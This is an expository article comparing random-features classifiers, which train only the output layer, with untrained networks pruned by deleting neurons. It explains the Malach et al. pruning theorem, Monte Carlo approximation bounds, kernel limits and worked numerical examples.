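# Training only the last layer of a random network compared with pruning its neurons

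## What are a random-features classifier and a pruned random network?

A neural network is a function made of units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to the result. People usually fit a network to data by starting from random weights and adjusting all of them. Two other methods keep most or all of the random weights. One trains only the weights of the last layer. The other deletes neurons from a random network until the remaining neurons fit the data, without training any weights. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that deleting neurons can do about as well as training the last layer, provided the network starts out wider by a polynomial factor.

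### The network and its loss

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, scaled so that its length ‖x‖ is at most 1. A two-layer network with k hidden neurons turns it into a single number:

g(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), with i running from 1 to k.

Hidden neuron i has d hidden weights, which form the vector wᵢ. The neuron multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds the products to get the inner product ⟨wᵢ, x⟩, and applies the activation function σ to the result. The usual choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. If σ were linear, g would be a weighted sum of the inputs, however many neurons it had. The output weight uᵢ is a single number that determines how much the neuron contributes to the total and whether it raises or lowers it. The number of hidden neurons is the network's width.

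In a random network, all these weights are drawn at random. Malach and colleagues draw the hidden vectors independently from one distribution, which can be any distribution over vectors of length at most 1. They draw the output weights uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1.

The squared loss measures how badly a network g fits the data. It is the average of (g(x) − y)² over inputs x with correct answers y. In training, the average is over N examples. In the theorem of Malach and colleagues, it is over the whole distribution that the data come from.

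In two-class classification, y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the sign of g(x) gives the network's choice. A small squared loss guarantees few mistakes, because an output with the wrong sign is at least 1 away from y and so has a squared error of at least 1. If the average squared error is 0.03, for example, the network misclassifies at most 3% of inputs. A large loss does not imply many mistakes, since an output of 10 for an input of class +1 is correct but has a squared error of 81.

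### Two ways to fit it

A random-features model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random values while its output weights are trained. The features are the outputs of the hidden neurons. A random-features classifier is the sign of the model's output.

Training a random-features classifier is an old and easy problem. Since the hidden weights never change, one can compute σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) once for every neuron and training example and store the values in a table with a row for each of the N examples and a column for each neuron. Training then means finding the weighted sum of the columns that comes closest to the N correct answers, which is ordinary linear regression. The squared loss is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the output weights, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the hidden weights were trained too, the loss would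 no longer be convex, because they affect the output only through σ and a multiplication by the output weights.

*Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) uses the same recipe of drawing the hidden weights, computing the features, and solving the convex problem, with a cap on the size of each output weight. The pruning theorem requires a similar cap, the coefficient bound C, which is the largest absolute value a trained output weight may take. Yehudai and Shamir (2019) point out in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that the learning problem is as easy as for a linear predictor, even though the resulting function of x is not linear.

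Pruning keeps every uᵢ as well as every wᵢ. The only choice left is a vector b with one entry per hidden neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron stays and 0 if it goes. The result,

g̃(x) = Σᵢ bᵢ uᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

is a neuron-subnetwork of g. (Deleting individual connections instead of whole neurons leaves a weight-subnetwork, a more flexible object, since a neuron can then lose some of its hidden weights and keep others.) The bowl is gone. An entry of b has no values between 0 and 1 through which a method could slide, and a network with 300 hidden neurons already has 2³⁰⁰ possible vectors b, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros.

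Every neuron-subnetwork is also a random-features model on the same neurons, in which each surviving neuron keeps its old output weight and each deleted neuron has an output weight of zero. So pruning can never beat the best choice of output weights on the same random layer. The converse fails at equal width, because some random-features models can't be matched by pruning a random network of the same width.

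### An example with four hidden neurons

Take inputs made of two numbers, x = (p, q), and a network with these four hidden neurons, whose output weights stand in for a random draw:

| Neuron | Hidden weights | What it computes | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | max(p, 0) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | max(−p, 0) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | max(q, 0) | 0.3 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | max(−q, 0) | −0.9 |

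Suppose the target is y = p. Because p equals max(p, 0) − max(−p, 0), training finds the output weights 1, −1, 0 and 0, which fit the target exactly. Pruning can't fit it exactly. The best option is to keep neurons 1 and 2, which gives 0.8p when p is positive and 0.5p when p is negative, so the output is off by 0.5 at the input (−1, 0). Every other option is worse. For example, without neuron 1 the network returns 0 at (1, 0), where the target is 1.

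Multiplying the whole output by one positive number reduces the largest error somewhat. A factor of about 1.54 changes the two slopes to 1.23 and 0.77 and lowers that error to 0.23. No other factor does better, because every factor keeps the slopes in the ratio of 8 to 5.

The signs of the output weights are a harder obstacle for pruning. Let the target be −max(p, 0), which training reaches with output weights −1, 0, 0 and 0. Only neuron 1 responds at (1, 0), and its original output weight is positive. Keeping it makes the output positive where the target is negative, so pruning does no better here than a network with no neurons.

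In general, training can produce every linear combination of the four features, which is a four-dimensional space of functions. Deleting neurons can produce only 2⁴ = 16 functions. Scaling these by any positive factor gives 15 rays and the zero function, which still omit almost all of the space. A wider network has more neuron-subnetworks, but still finitely many, at most 2ᵏ for width k. Pruning can therefore match trained output weights only approximately, and the random network must be wider than the model it approximates.

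Extra width helps because it offers more output weights to choose from. Suppose a layer had a hundred copies of neuron 1 and a hundred of neuron 2, each with its own random output weight between −1 and 1. About five copies of neuron 1 would have an output weight between 0.85 and 0.95, and the chance that none would is 0.6%. The same holds for copies of neuron 2 and the interval from −0.95 to −0.85. Keeping one such copy of each neuron, deleting the rest and dividing the output by 0.9 would bring the largest error in fitting y = p below 0.06. A real random layer contains no exact copies, and when d is large even near-copies are rare, so the actual proof has to use the extra width differently.

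### What it means for the two to match

The pruned network has to match a random-features model with n neurons, though "match" could mean several things. Its starting width, k, is the number of hidden neurons before any are deleted.

The strictest reading is that the two networks compute the same function, which the example shows can happen only by chance. A natural weaker requirement is ε-approximation, where the two outputs differ by at most ε at every input in a given ball, such as all x of length at most 1.

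Under a looser reading, the pruned network's loss only has to be no more than ε above the other's. Networks can meet this condition and still be quite different functions. For example, if every input in the data had p ≥ 0, neuron 1 alone, multiplied by 1.25, would fit y = p with zero loss, even though it returns 0 wherever p is negative.

Neither reading limits the width, and without a limit the claim means little, because an enormously wide random network contains a subnetwork for almost anything. The theorem of Malach and colleagues supplies a limit. If a random-features model with n neurons reliably reaches a loss of at most ε, then so does some neuron-subnetwork of a random network whose width k is polynomial in n, C, 1/ε and a few other quantities. Polynomial growth means that doubling n multiplies the required width by at most some fixed factor. Under exponential growth, adding a constant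 number of neurons to the model would be enough to double the required width. A polynomial can still be very large, so pruning may require a much wider network than the random-features model it matches.

The theorem also allows the pruned network's whole output to be multiplied by a positive scale factor c. Without it, the output can have the right shape but the wrong size, because trained output weights may be as large as C while random ones are at most 1, and because the output's size also depends on how many neurons survive. Malach and colleagues leave c out when they restate their result as an equivalence, but it makes a difference under squared loss, as in the example above.

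For a classifier it makes none. Multiplying a number by a positive c leaves its sign alone, so c·g̃ and g̃ assign every input to the same class. Malach and colleagues use this for finite datasets with labels +1 and −1. Suppose c·g̃(x) is within 1/2 of y on every example. Then it lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when y = 1 and between −1.5 and −0.5 when y = −1. The unscaled g̃(x) has the same sign, and so the pruned network classifies every example correctly with no trained number in it at all. (A negative c would swap the two classes, which is why the theorem insists on c > 0.)

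### Where the two ideas came from

Random hidden layers date back to the first trainable neural networks. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a hypothetical machine with a retina of sensory points wired to association units. Each association unit received connections from randomly scattered points and fired when the excitatory impulses outweighed the inhibitory ones by a fixed threshold. Learning changed each unit's "value", the strength of the impulses it sent to the response units, but kept the random connections fixed. This is close to a random-features classifier, except that the values grew through activity and reinforcement rather than being chosen to minimize a loss.

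The modern random-features classifier began as a way to save computing time. Kernel machines, a leading family of classifiers in the 2000s, use a similarity score for every pair of training examples, so the table of scores becomes too large to handle easily when the dataset is large. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) replaced the table with a modest number of random features whose inner products approximate the similarity scores, and trained a linear model on those features. On a dataset of 522,000 examples of forest cover, one version of the method reached 2.2% test error in 25 minutes, while an exact kernel machine needed 44 hours to reach the same error.

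Pruning comes from a different line of work. Engineers had long deleted weights from trained networks to make them smaller, but found the pruned networks hard to train from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that whether these networks trained well depended on their starting values. They trained a network, deleted the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained again. In small image-recognition networks, subnetworks with at most 10 to 20% of the weights matched the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps. The same subnetworks did much worse when given new random values. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that any dense, randomly initialized network contains such a subnetwork, which they called a "winning ticket". The hypothesis has not led to a practical shortcut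 because nobody has a good way to identify the tickets before training, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes.

A winning ticket still has to be trained. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues noticed that some tickets beat random guessing before any training. They searched for subnetworks that would do well untrained, and the best reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues improved the search in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They found an untrained subnetwork inside a large random network that matched the accuracy of a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. They conjectured that every sufficiently large random network contains an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of parameters.

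They argued for this by counting subnetworks. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork is close enough to a good network, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them is good is then roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the width grows. This estimate treats overlapping subnetworks as independent, and it doesn't give a useful width. If a good network has 1,000 weights and each random weight has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Malach and colleagues gave the first proof of the conjecture, which included a polynomial bound on the width.

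The literature now calls the trainable subnetworks weak lottery tickets and the untrained ones strong lottery tickets. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proofs to attention, the central component of language models. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and finding them as the remaining problem. Nearly all of this theory is about deleting individual weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) notes that deleting whole neurons has received much less theoretical attention, although it speeds up a network more directly on ordinary hardware.

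## How good can a classifier be when only the output layer is trained?

Pruning neurons can never do better than a random-features model with the best output weights on the same random neurons. How well such a model does depends heavily on the target function. The easiest targets are averages over random neurons.

### Targets that are averages over random neurons

Let the target be

f(x) = E_w[h(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩)].

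Here E_w averages over the distribution of the hidden vectors, and h(w) is the weight that f gives to the neuron with hidden vector w. Assume that |h(w)| ≤ C for every w. Such an f amounts to a network with one hidden neuron for every possible w, and a random layer of n neurons is a sample from it. Giving neuron i the output weight h(wᵢ)/n makes the network's output

f̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(wᵢ) σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

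a sample average whose expected value is f(x). Estimating an average from random draws is the Monte Carlo method, and its error typically shrinks like 1/√n. Since C limits h here, the output weights themselves are at most C/n.

Yehudai and Shamir turned this into a guarantee for all inputs at once. They draw each hidden weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which keeps ‖w‖ at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all x of length at most 1 is then no more than

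(LC/√n)(4 + √(2 log(1/δ))),

where log is the natural logarithm. For the ReLU, L is 1, and the two terms in the bracket come from two steps.

The first step bounds the expected value of the largest error. A standard symmetrization argument shows that it is at most twice the expected maximum over x of |(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ h(wᵢ) σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)|, where each ξᵢ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Applying the ReLU and multiplying by h(wᵢ) stretches differences by at most a factor of C, so a second standard result allows both to be removed if the bound is multiplied by 2C. The remaining quantity is 1/n times the length of the vector Σᵢ ξᵢwᵢ. This length could be as large as n, but the random signs make the vectors partly cancel, so it is at most √n on average. The expected largest error is therefore at most 2 × 2C × √n/n = 4C/√n.

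The second step allows for bad luck. Redrawing one neuron changes the largest error by at most 2C/n. McDiarmid's inequality concerns quantities that depend this weakly on each of n independent draws, and it implies that the largest error exceeds its expected value by t with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2C²)). Setting this probability equal to δ gives t = C√(2 log(1/δ))/√n, which is the second term. (The appendix by Yehudai and Shamir has a 4 in place of the 2 in the exponent, but their final bound agrees with the 2.)

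With C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bracket equals 7.04, so 4,950 neurons guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 495,000. Lowering δ to one in a million makes the guarantee much more certain but raises the first figure only to 8,570. Increasing C has a larger effect, because n grows with its square.

The input dimension d doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, and Malach and colleagues note the same of their own width bound for such targets, but it affects the bound through C. With these hidden weights, ⟨w, x⟩ has variance ‖x‖²/(3d), so the mean square of a ReLU neuron's output is at most 1/(6d), and |f(x)| can't exceed C/√(6d). A target that reaches the value 1 anywhere therefore needs C ≥ √(6d), which is about 69 for images of 784 pixels. The bound then requires 23 million neurons to guarantee an error below 0.1. Most of them are needed to cover the worst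 input. At any single input, the Monte Carlo error has a standard deviation of at most C/√(6dn), which for the same C is 1/√n, so 100 neurons bring the typical error down to 0.1.

### Linear functions, polynomials and smooth functions

All this is useful only if familiar functions have a modest C, as linear functions do. For example, suppose the target is the first input coordinate, f(x) = x₁, and h(w) = 6d·w₁. Because w and −w are equally likely and σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for the ReLU, E_w[w₁σ(⟨w, x⟩)] is half of E_w[w₁⟨w, x⟩]. Of the d products in w₁⟨w, x⟩, only w₁²x₁ has a nonzero mean, which is x₁/(3d). The average of h(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩) is therefore exactly x₁. Since |w₁| is at most 1/√d, C is 6√d, about 2.4 times the smallest C possible for any target that reaches 1.

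For polynomials of higher degree, Yehudai and Shamir assume an activation function with a power series. Then σ(⟨w, x⟩) is a sum of products of input coordinates, each multiplied by a matching product of hidden weights. They build h from Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal to one another on a cube, and choose their coefficients so that the average over w leaves the wanted polynomial. For degree q, and coefficients no larger than 1, their bound on |h| is (12d)^(2q²), times a factor that depends on the activation function. With d = 10 the bound grows like this:

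| Degree q | Monomials of degree at most q | (12d)^(2q²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14,400 |
| 2 | 66 | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 286 | 2.7 × 10³⁷ |

At any fixed degree this is a polynomial in d. Low-degree polynomials are therefore learnable in the sense that a random layer of polynomial width contains a good fit, and convex training finds one at least as good. But the required width grows with the square of the last column, so the guarantee is useless in practice from degree 2 on. Some growth is unavoidable, because n neurons span at most n dimensions and the number of independent monomials rises quickly with the degree.

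The proof also has a gap, because it drops the powers above q in the series of σ, and these don't average to zero. For example, with one input coordinate and σ(z) = eᶻ, the average of 3w·e^(wx) over w between −1 and 1 is x + x³/10 + …, not x. The construction is exact when σ is a polynomial of degree q, and otherwise only approximate. For the ReLU, which has no power series at zero, Yehudai and Shamir only sketch an argument that uses random biases and extra linear and constant terms to turn ReLUs into exponentials.

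A result that avoids power series altogether comes from Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*. Their targets are all functions of bounded slope on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, and they measure the root-mean-square error over the cube. Write R for the target's steepest slope divided by the allowed error. A width of

exp(O(min(R² log(d/R² + 2), d log(R²/d + 2))))

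is then enough with probability 0.9. The proof first replaces the target by a sum of slow sine waves, which is possible because a function of bounded slope has little high-frequency content. Each wave varies in only one direction, so one can write it as an average over random ReLUs with biases. Sampling then works as before.

For a fixed R, the required width is d raised to a power of order R². This is polynomial in d, but halving the allowed error quadruples the exponent. A lower bound of the same form shows that this width is close to the minimum needed. The polynomial growth is a little less surprising than it looks, because a function of slope at most 1 on this cube has a standard deviation of at most 2/π ≈ 0.64 in any dimension, so a constant already fits it with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.64. Hsu and colleagues point out that earlier bounds for the worst-case error over all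 inputs were always exponential in d.

### Learning the output weights from examples

A learner doesn't know h, and has to find the output weights from N examples. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* contains a bound on the resulting loss for new inputs. It applies to features between −1 and 1 and to losses that depend on the product y·g(x), such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), which penalizes wrong answers and also right answers that are too close to zero. For the hinge loss, the expected loss exceeds that of the best function of the form E_w[h(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩)] with |h| ≤ C by at most a constant times

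C(1/√N + 1/√n)√(log(1/δ)).

The first term comes from having few examples and the second from having few neurons. The proof gives the constants, and with C = 1 and δ = 0.01 the bound is 15.0/√N + 4.0/√n and holds with probability 98%. Keeping each term below 0.1 takes about 22,600 examples and 1,630 neurons. The terms are equal at about 14 examples per neuron, and adding neurons well beyond that point hardly lowers the bound.

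The theorem applies to a target fixed before the neurons are drawn. It doesn't imply that one random layer works for every function in the class at once, which would contradict known lower bounds for fixed features. C also depends on the sampling distribution, and is large when the target relies on neurons that the distribution rarely produces.

Rahimi and Recht tested the method in 2008 against AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by selecting simple rules one at a time, each focused on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Both methods used decision stumps, rules that check whether one input coordinate exceeds a threshold. AdaBoost searched for good stumps, while the random method chose the coordinate and threshold at random. On three datasets, the random method needed more stumps to reach a given accuracy, but it came close to AdaBoost's accuracy 10 to 1,000 times faster. One dataset,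 on recognizing human activities, was a hard test because about 200 of its 223 coordinates were irrelevant, so roughly nine in ten random stumps must have been useless. Rahimi and Recht also dropped the cap on the output weights. In 500 runs on another of the datasets, the largest trained weight shrank as the number of stumps grew, so the cap would have made no difference.

### The infinitely wide limit

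Multiply a neuron's outputs for two inputs x and x′, and average this product over all the neurons. As the layer gets wider, the average approaches

K(x, x′) = E_w[σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩)],

which is a kernel, the similarity score that a kernel machine uses. If training penalizes the sum of the squared output weights, the fitted function depends on the features only through such products. Training the output layer of an infinitely wide random network is therefore the same as running a kernel machine with the kernel K. Rahimi and Recht went the other way, from a chosen kernel to random features.

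For the ReLU with Gaussian hidden weights, the kernel has a closed form. If θ is the angle between the two inputs, then

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2019) proved in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that averages over random neurons can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded set. The proof requires only that the activation function is not a polynomial and that the distribution of hidden weights and biases gives some probability to every region of their space.

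The network needs biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum. Without them, a ReLU network satisfies g(tx) = t·g(x) for every positive t, so it assigns the same class to all inputs on a ray from the origin. No matter how wide the network is, it cannot distinguish a small ball around the origin from a shell enclosing that ball. Appending a constant coordinate to every input solves the problem, because the hidden weight on that coordinate acts as a bias. Malach and colleagues remark that the limit contains all continuous functions whenever σ is not a polynomial, but for the ReLU this is true only with the extra coordinate.

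### Fitting a finite set of examples

The universality result does not specify how wide the network must be, but we can derive a width if we only require the network to fit N given examples exactly. Let Z be the N × n table of features and y the list of labels. An exact fit requires output weights u with Zu = y, which is a system of N equations in n unknowns. This system has a solution for every possible y if and only if the rows of Z are linearly independent.

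Whether a wide random layer has this property depends on the N × N matrix G of expected feature products, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is K(xᵢ, xⱼ). For a list a of N numbers with squares adding up to 1,

aᵀGa = E_w[(Σᵢ aᵢσ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩))²].

The smallest value this can take is the smallest eigenvalue of G, written λ. λ is positive unless some weighted sum of the examples' features cancels across all neurons, in which case λ is zero and the network cannot fit some lists of labels at any width.

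A finite layer has the matrix Ĝ = ZZᵀ/n instead of G. Malach and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work on training wide networks to show that if n exceeds 64N² log²(N/δ)/λ², then with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest eigenvalue of Ĝ is at least three quarters of λ. Each entry of Ĝ is an average of n bounded products, so it differs from the corresponding entry of G by around 1/√n. Errors of that size in all N² entries can shift an eigenvalue by around N/√n. Keeping this shift below λ/4 requires n to be proportional to N²/λ², which explains the form of the bound apart from the logarithm.

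The output weights u = ZᵀĜ⁻¹y/n then fit every label exactly. For the ReLU and labels of ±1, each weight is at most 4N/(3λn) in absolute value, because each column of Z and the vector y have length at most √N and Ĝ⁻¹ stretches vectors by a factor of at most 4/(3λ). Malach and colleagues state the larger bound 4LN/(3λ) because they don't divide the finite matrix by n. The larger bound also holds, and they use it as the coefficient bound in their pruning theorem.

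The eigenvalue λ is smaller when the examples are harder to tell apart. For two inputs of length 1 and Gaussian hidden weights, λ is 1/2 − K(x, x′). It is 0.34 when the inputs are at right angles and 0.0073 when they are 10 degrees apart, which makes 1/λ² about 2,200 times as large. For identical inputs λ must be zero, since no function gives one input two different labels.

The lemma is useless as a practical guide to width. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 8.5 billion even before the division by λ². If the hidden weights lie between −1/√d and 1/√d, λ can't exceed 1/(6d), because the smallest eigenvalue is at most the average of the diagonal entries. For images of 784 pixels, the formula then gives a width above 10¹⁷. The true requirement is at least N, since with fewer neurons than examples some labels have no exact fit, but nothing suggests that it is anywhere near the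 formula's value. The lemma does show that a width polynomial in N and 1/λ is enough. It also covers labels assigned at random, so an exact fit of this kind doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs.

### How the error on new inputs falls

For new inputs, the rate at which all the eigenvalues of the kernel fall matters more than the smallest one. If they fall quickly, a few patterns account for most of the variation in the features, and a learner needs fewer examples to pin them down. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, express this as a power law. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−β), the squared loss in excess of the lowest possible falls like N^(−α) with

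α = 2s/(2s + 1/β),

where s measures how well the target lines up with the leading patterns. With s = 1/2 and β = 2, for example, α is 2/3, and ten times as many examples divide the excess loss by 4.6.

The rate comes from the standard 2007 analysis of kernel regression. Bi and Calhoun add that a finite random layer keeps the same exponent if its width grows polynomially with N and its kernel converges to K fast enough. Their formulas need some care because they print the eigenvalues as falling like i^(−1/β), which doesn't agree with the rest of the calculation, and their exponent for the width would require more neurons the faster the random kernel converges.

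*A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* (Tian, 2025) bounds the expected squared error of the Monte Carlo estimate by a constant times E_w[h(w)²]/n. The bound depends on the mean square of h rather than its largest value, so a target with large h for only a few rare neurons needs less width than its C suggests. Tian then builds deeper features by feeding one kernel into another, still training only the outermost weights, and describes targets for which these need far fewer samples than the ordinary features. But Tian treats an upper bound on the ordinary features' error as though the error could never be smaller, so the comparison is only between two guarantees, and trained output weights may do better than either.

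### Separating whole classes

A classifier only has to put two classes on opposite sides of zero, which is easier than reproducing a target function. If the classes are closed, bounded and disjoint, some continuous function equals +1 on one and −1 on the other, so a wide enough random ReLU layer with biases can separate them, though this argument doesn't show how wide the layer must be.

Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, give explicit widths for networks with two random ReLU layers followed by a trained output layer. (They count only hidden layers, so their "two-layer" network has one more layer than the two-layer networks discussed so far.) Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and the classes are at least a distance γ apart. If the classes consist of finitely many points, the first layer's width has to grow only with the logarithm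 of the number of points, and roughly with γ⁻⁸. The second layer's width grows as a power of the number of points, with an exponent that is polynomial in 1/γ. Even for a gap as large as 1/2, this exponent contains a factor of 2⁸ = 256. They expect that a better proof would reduce the exponent, since other work indicates that memorizing points takes a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of points.

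If the classes are infinite and each is a union of balls of radius r, the second layer's width is exponential in r²d, so r must be about 1/√d or less to keep the layer's width manageable. For general shapes, the exponent contains the square of the mean width, which measures how far a set extends in a random direction. The full unit ball has a mean width of about √d, which makes the layer exponentially wide in d. For data in a few low-dimensional subspaces, the mean width is about the square root of the subspaces' dimension, so the number of input coordinates matters much less than the number of directions in which the data vary. This may partly explain why random layers do better on real data than worst-case bounds suggest.

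*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) shows exactly when a finite ReLU network can separate two classes with a positive margin, even if the classes extend to infinity. The condition is that finitely many closed convex sets can cover each class, with every set covering one class at a positive distance from every set covering the other. Two hidden layers are then enough. The paper's result for random hidden weights needs a further condition on the geometry of the covering sets.

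### Accuracy on real data

In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested how well random ReLU features do in practice by comparing 2,000 random neurons with 2,000 random Fourier features, which are sinusoids of random frequency. The datasets included MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes; adult, which has two classes; and covtype, which has records of forest cover.

| Dataset | Random ReLU features | Random Fourier features |
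|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| adult | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| covtype | 76.9% | 81.6% |

An accuracy of 95.1% from 2,000 neurons is far better than the worst-case bounds suggest, but it is not a strong result for MNIST. Convolutional networks with every layer trained had passed 99% on the same digits by 1998, so the error rate with the random layer was roughly five times as high. Part of that difference is due to architecture, since a convolutional network uses the layout of the pixels and a random layer does not.

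Sun and colleagues made a more direct comparison on artificial data, using the rapidly oscillating target sin(8π(x₁x₃ + x₂x₄)), where (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) are points on two circles. They trained random-features models with 20 to 5,120 hidden neurons, then trained networks of the same shape with the hidden weights included. The fully trained networks were only slightly better. Networks with one more layer and the same total number of parameters did much better at every size, so on this target an extra layer helped more than training the hidden weights. Training the hidden weights can matter far more for other targets, because a random-features model may have to be exponentially large to approximate even a single ReLU neuron.

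## Why can deleting neurons imitate trained output weights?

A real random layer holds no copies of a neuron, so pruning can't just keep a copy with the right output weight. Malach and colleagues divide the wide network into many small networks, prune each one to approximate its own trained version, and average the results. Each pruned network approximates its trained version poorly, but the errors mostly cancel in the average.

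### The theorem

The theorem compares two networks whose hidden vectors come from the same distribution. One has n hidden neurons and trained output weights. The other has k hidden neurons and random output weights, and the only permitted change is to delete neurons. There are five assumptions:

- The inputs x have length at most 1 and the correct answers y lie between −1 and 1. Their distribution can be anything within those limits.
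- The activation function σ has slope at most L everywhere, and |σ(0)| ≤ L. (The printed condition lacks the absolute value, but the proof needs it.)
- The hidden vectors are independent draws from one distribution over vectors of length at most 1. Every neuron's output then lies between −2L and 2L, or between 0 and 1 for the ReLU.
- With probability above 1 − δ, a fresh draw of n hidden vectors has output weights, none larger than C in absolute value, that give a squared loss of at most ε.
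- The wide network's output weights are independent uniform draws from the interval [−1, 1].

If k is at least a certain polynomial in C, n, L, 1/ε and 1/δ, then with high probability the wide network contains a neuron-subnetwork g̃ that, when multiplied by some number c > 0, has a loss of at most ε.

The fourth assumption has to cover typical draws of n hidden neurons, because the wide network has its own hidden neurons and will not contain those from a single lucky draw. Even if only one draw in ten had good output weights, the same proof would work with about ten times the width.

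### The converse

In the other direction, a neuron-subnetwork is already a random-features model with some output weights set to zero. With the scale factor included, its output weights c·bᵢ·uᵢ are at most c in absolute value. But converting a trained model to a pruned network and back gives a model with k hidden neurons instead of the original n.

The converse implies that any limit on random-features models also applies to pruning. Da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale (2023), in *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets*, call the equivalence a "negative result" because random-features models can't efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron. That description fits the converse, but the theorem itself is a positive result, and it is the only half of the equivalence that needs a real proof. It says that pruning works wherever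 training the output layer works with moderate output weights.

### One output weight, with numbers

Suppose every hidden neuron computes the same feature, so only the sum of the surviving output weights matters, and the target output weight is 0.6. The random output weights are drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and we keep only the neurons whose weight lies between 0.55 and 0.65. This window has length 0.1 and the full interval has length 2, so about 5% of the neurons survive. If deleted neurons count as zero, the average output weight over all neurons is about 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Multiplying by 20, the reciprocal of the survival rate, brings the average back to about 0.6.

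The average is accurate only if there are enough copies. After the rescaling, a copy with random output weight u contributes 20u if it survives, which happens with probability 0.05, and nothing otherwise. Its mean contribution is 0.6. The mean square is 0.05 × 400 × 0.361 = 7.22, so the variance is 7.22 − 0.36 = 6.86 and the standard deviation is 2.62. An average over M copies has a standard deviation of 2.62/√M, which falls to 0.05 at about 2,740 copies. About 137 of them survive, and their output weights add up to about 82. Multiplying this total by the scale factor c = 20/2,740 ≈ 0.0073 gives about 0.6.

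Nearly all the remaining error comes from the number of surviving copies, which typically varies by about 11 in either direction. Differences among their output weights add little error, so a narrower window doesn't help here. With a window of length 0.01, only 0.5% of the copies survive, so the same precision requires about 28,700 copies.

Averaging works even when every neuron computes a different feature. Keeping one neuron whose output weight is close to 0.6 would be simpler, but that requires real copies.

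The surviving neurons' output weights can be far from the target, as long as each neuron's expected contribution is proportional to its target weight. For a target of 0.6, one could keep every copy whose output weight exceeds t = √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.63. Under the uniform distribution, the expected contribution is the integral of u/2 from t to 1, which equals (1 − t²)/4 = 0.15. This is a quarter of the target, so the rescaling factor is 4. About 18% of the copies survive, and 650 copies are enough for a standard deviation of 0.05. For a general target v between −1 and 1, one would keep neurons whose output weight has the same sign as v and an absolute value above √(1 − |v|). Malach and colleagues use windows, which make the argument easier to follow but require more neurons.

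### From one weight to a whole network

The full proof divides the wide network's k hidden neurons into m blocks of n neurons, so that k = mn. Each block has the same kind of random hidden layer as the trained model in the theorem, so with probability above 1 − δ, good output weights exist for it. The proof deletes every block for which they don't exist. If there are enough blocks, the proof is very unlikely to delete more than a fraction 2δ of them. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities is likely to be from its expected value.

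In each remaining block, dividing a good set of trained output weights by C puts them in [−1, 1], the same range as the random output weights. Each neuron's scaled weight is its target v̄. The targets depend on the data and the block's hidden vectors but not on its random output weights. So once the targets are fixed, the random output weights are still independent uniform draws, and each neuron survives with some probability, independently of the others.

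Malach and colleagues keep a neuron if its random output weight u is within a small distance ε′ of the target v̄, and they give every neuron the survival probability ε′/2. That probability is right only for a target of exactly 1 or −1, where half of the window of accepted weights, which has length 2ε′, lies outside [−1, 1]. Away from the ends, the whole window lies inside the interval, and the survival probability is ε′. A single rescaling factor can't correct for both. With the factor 2/ε′, a target of 1 would come out as about 1 but a target of 0.6 as 1.2, so the average would converge to the wrong function however wide the network was.

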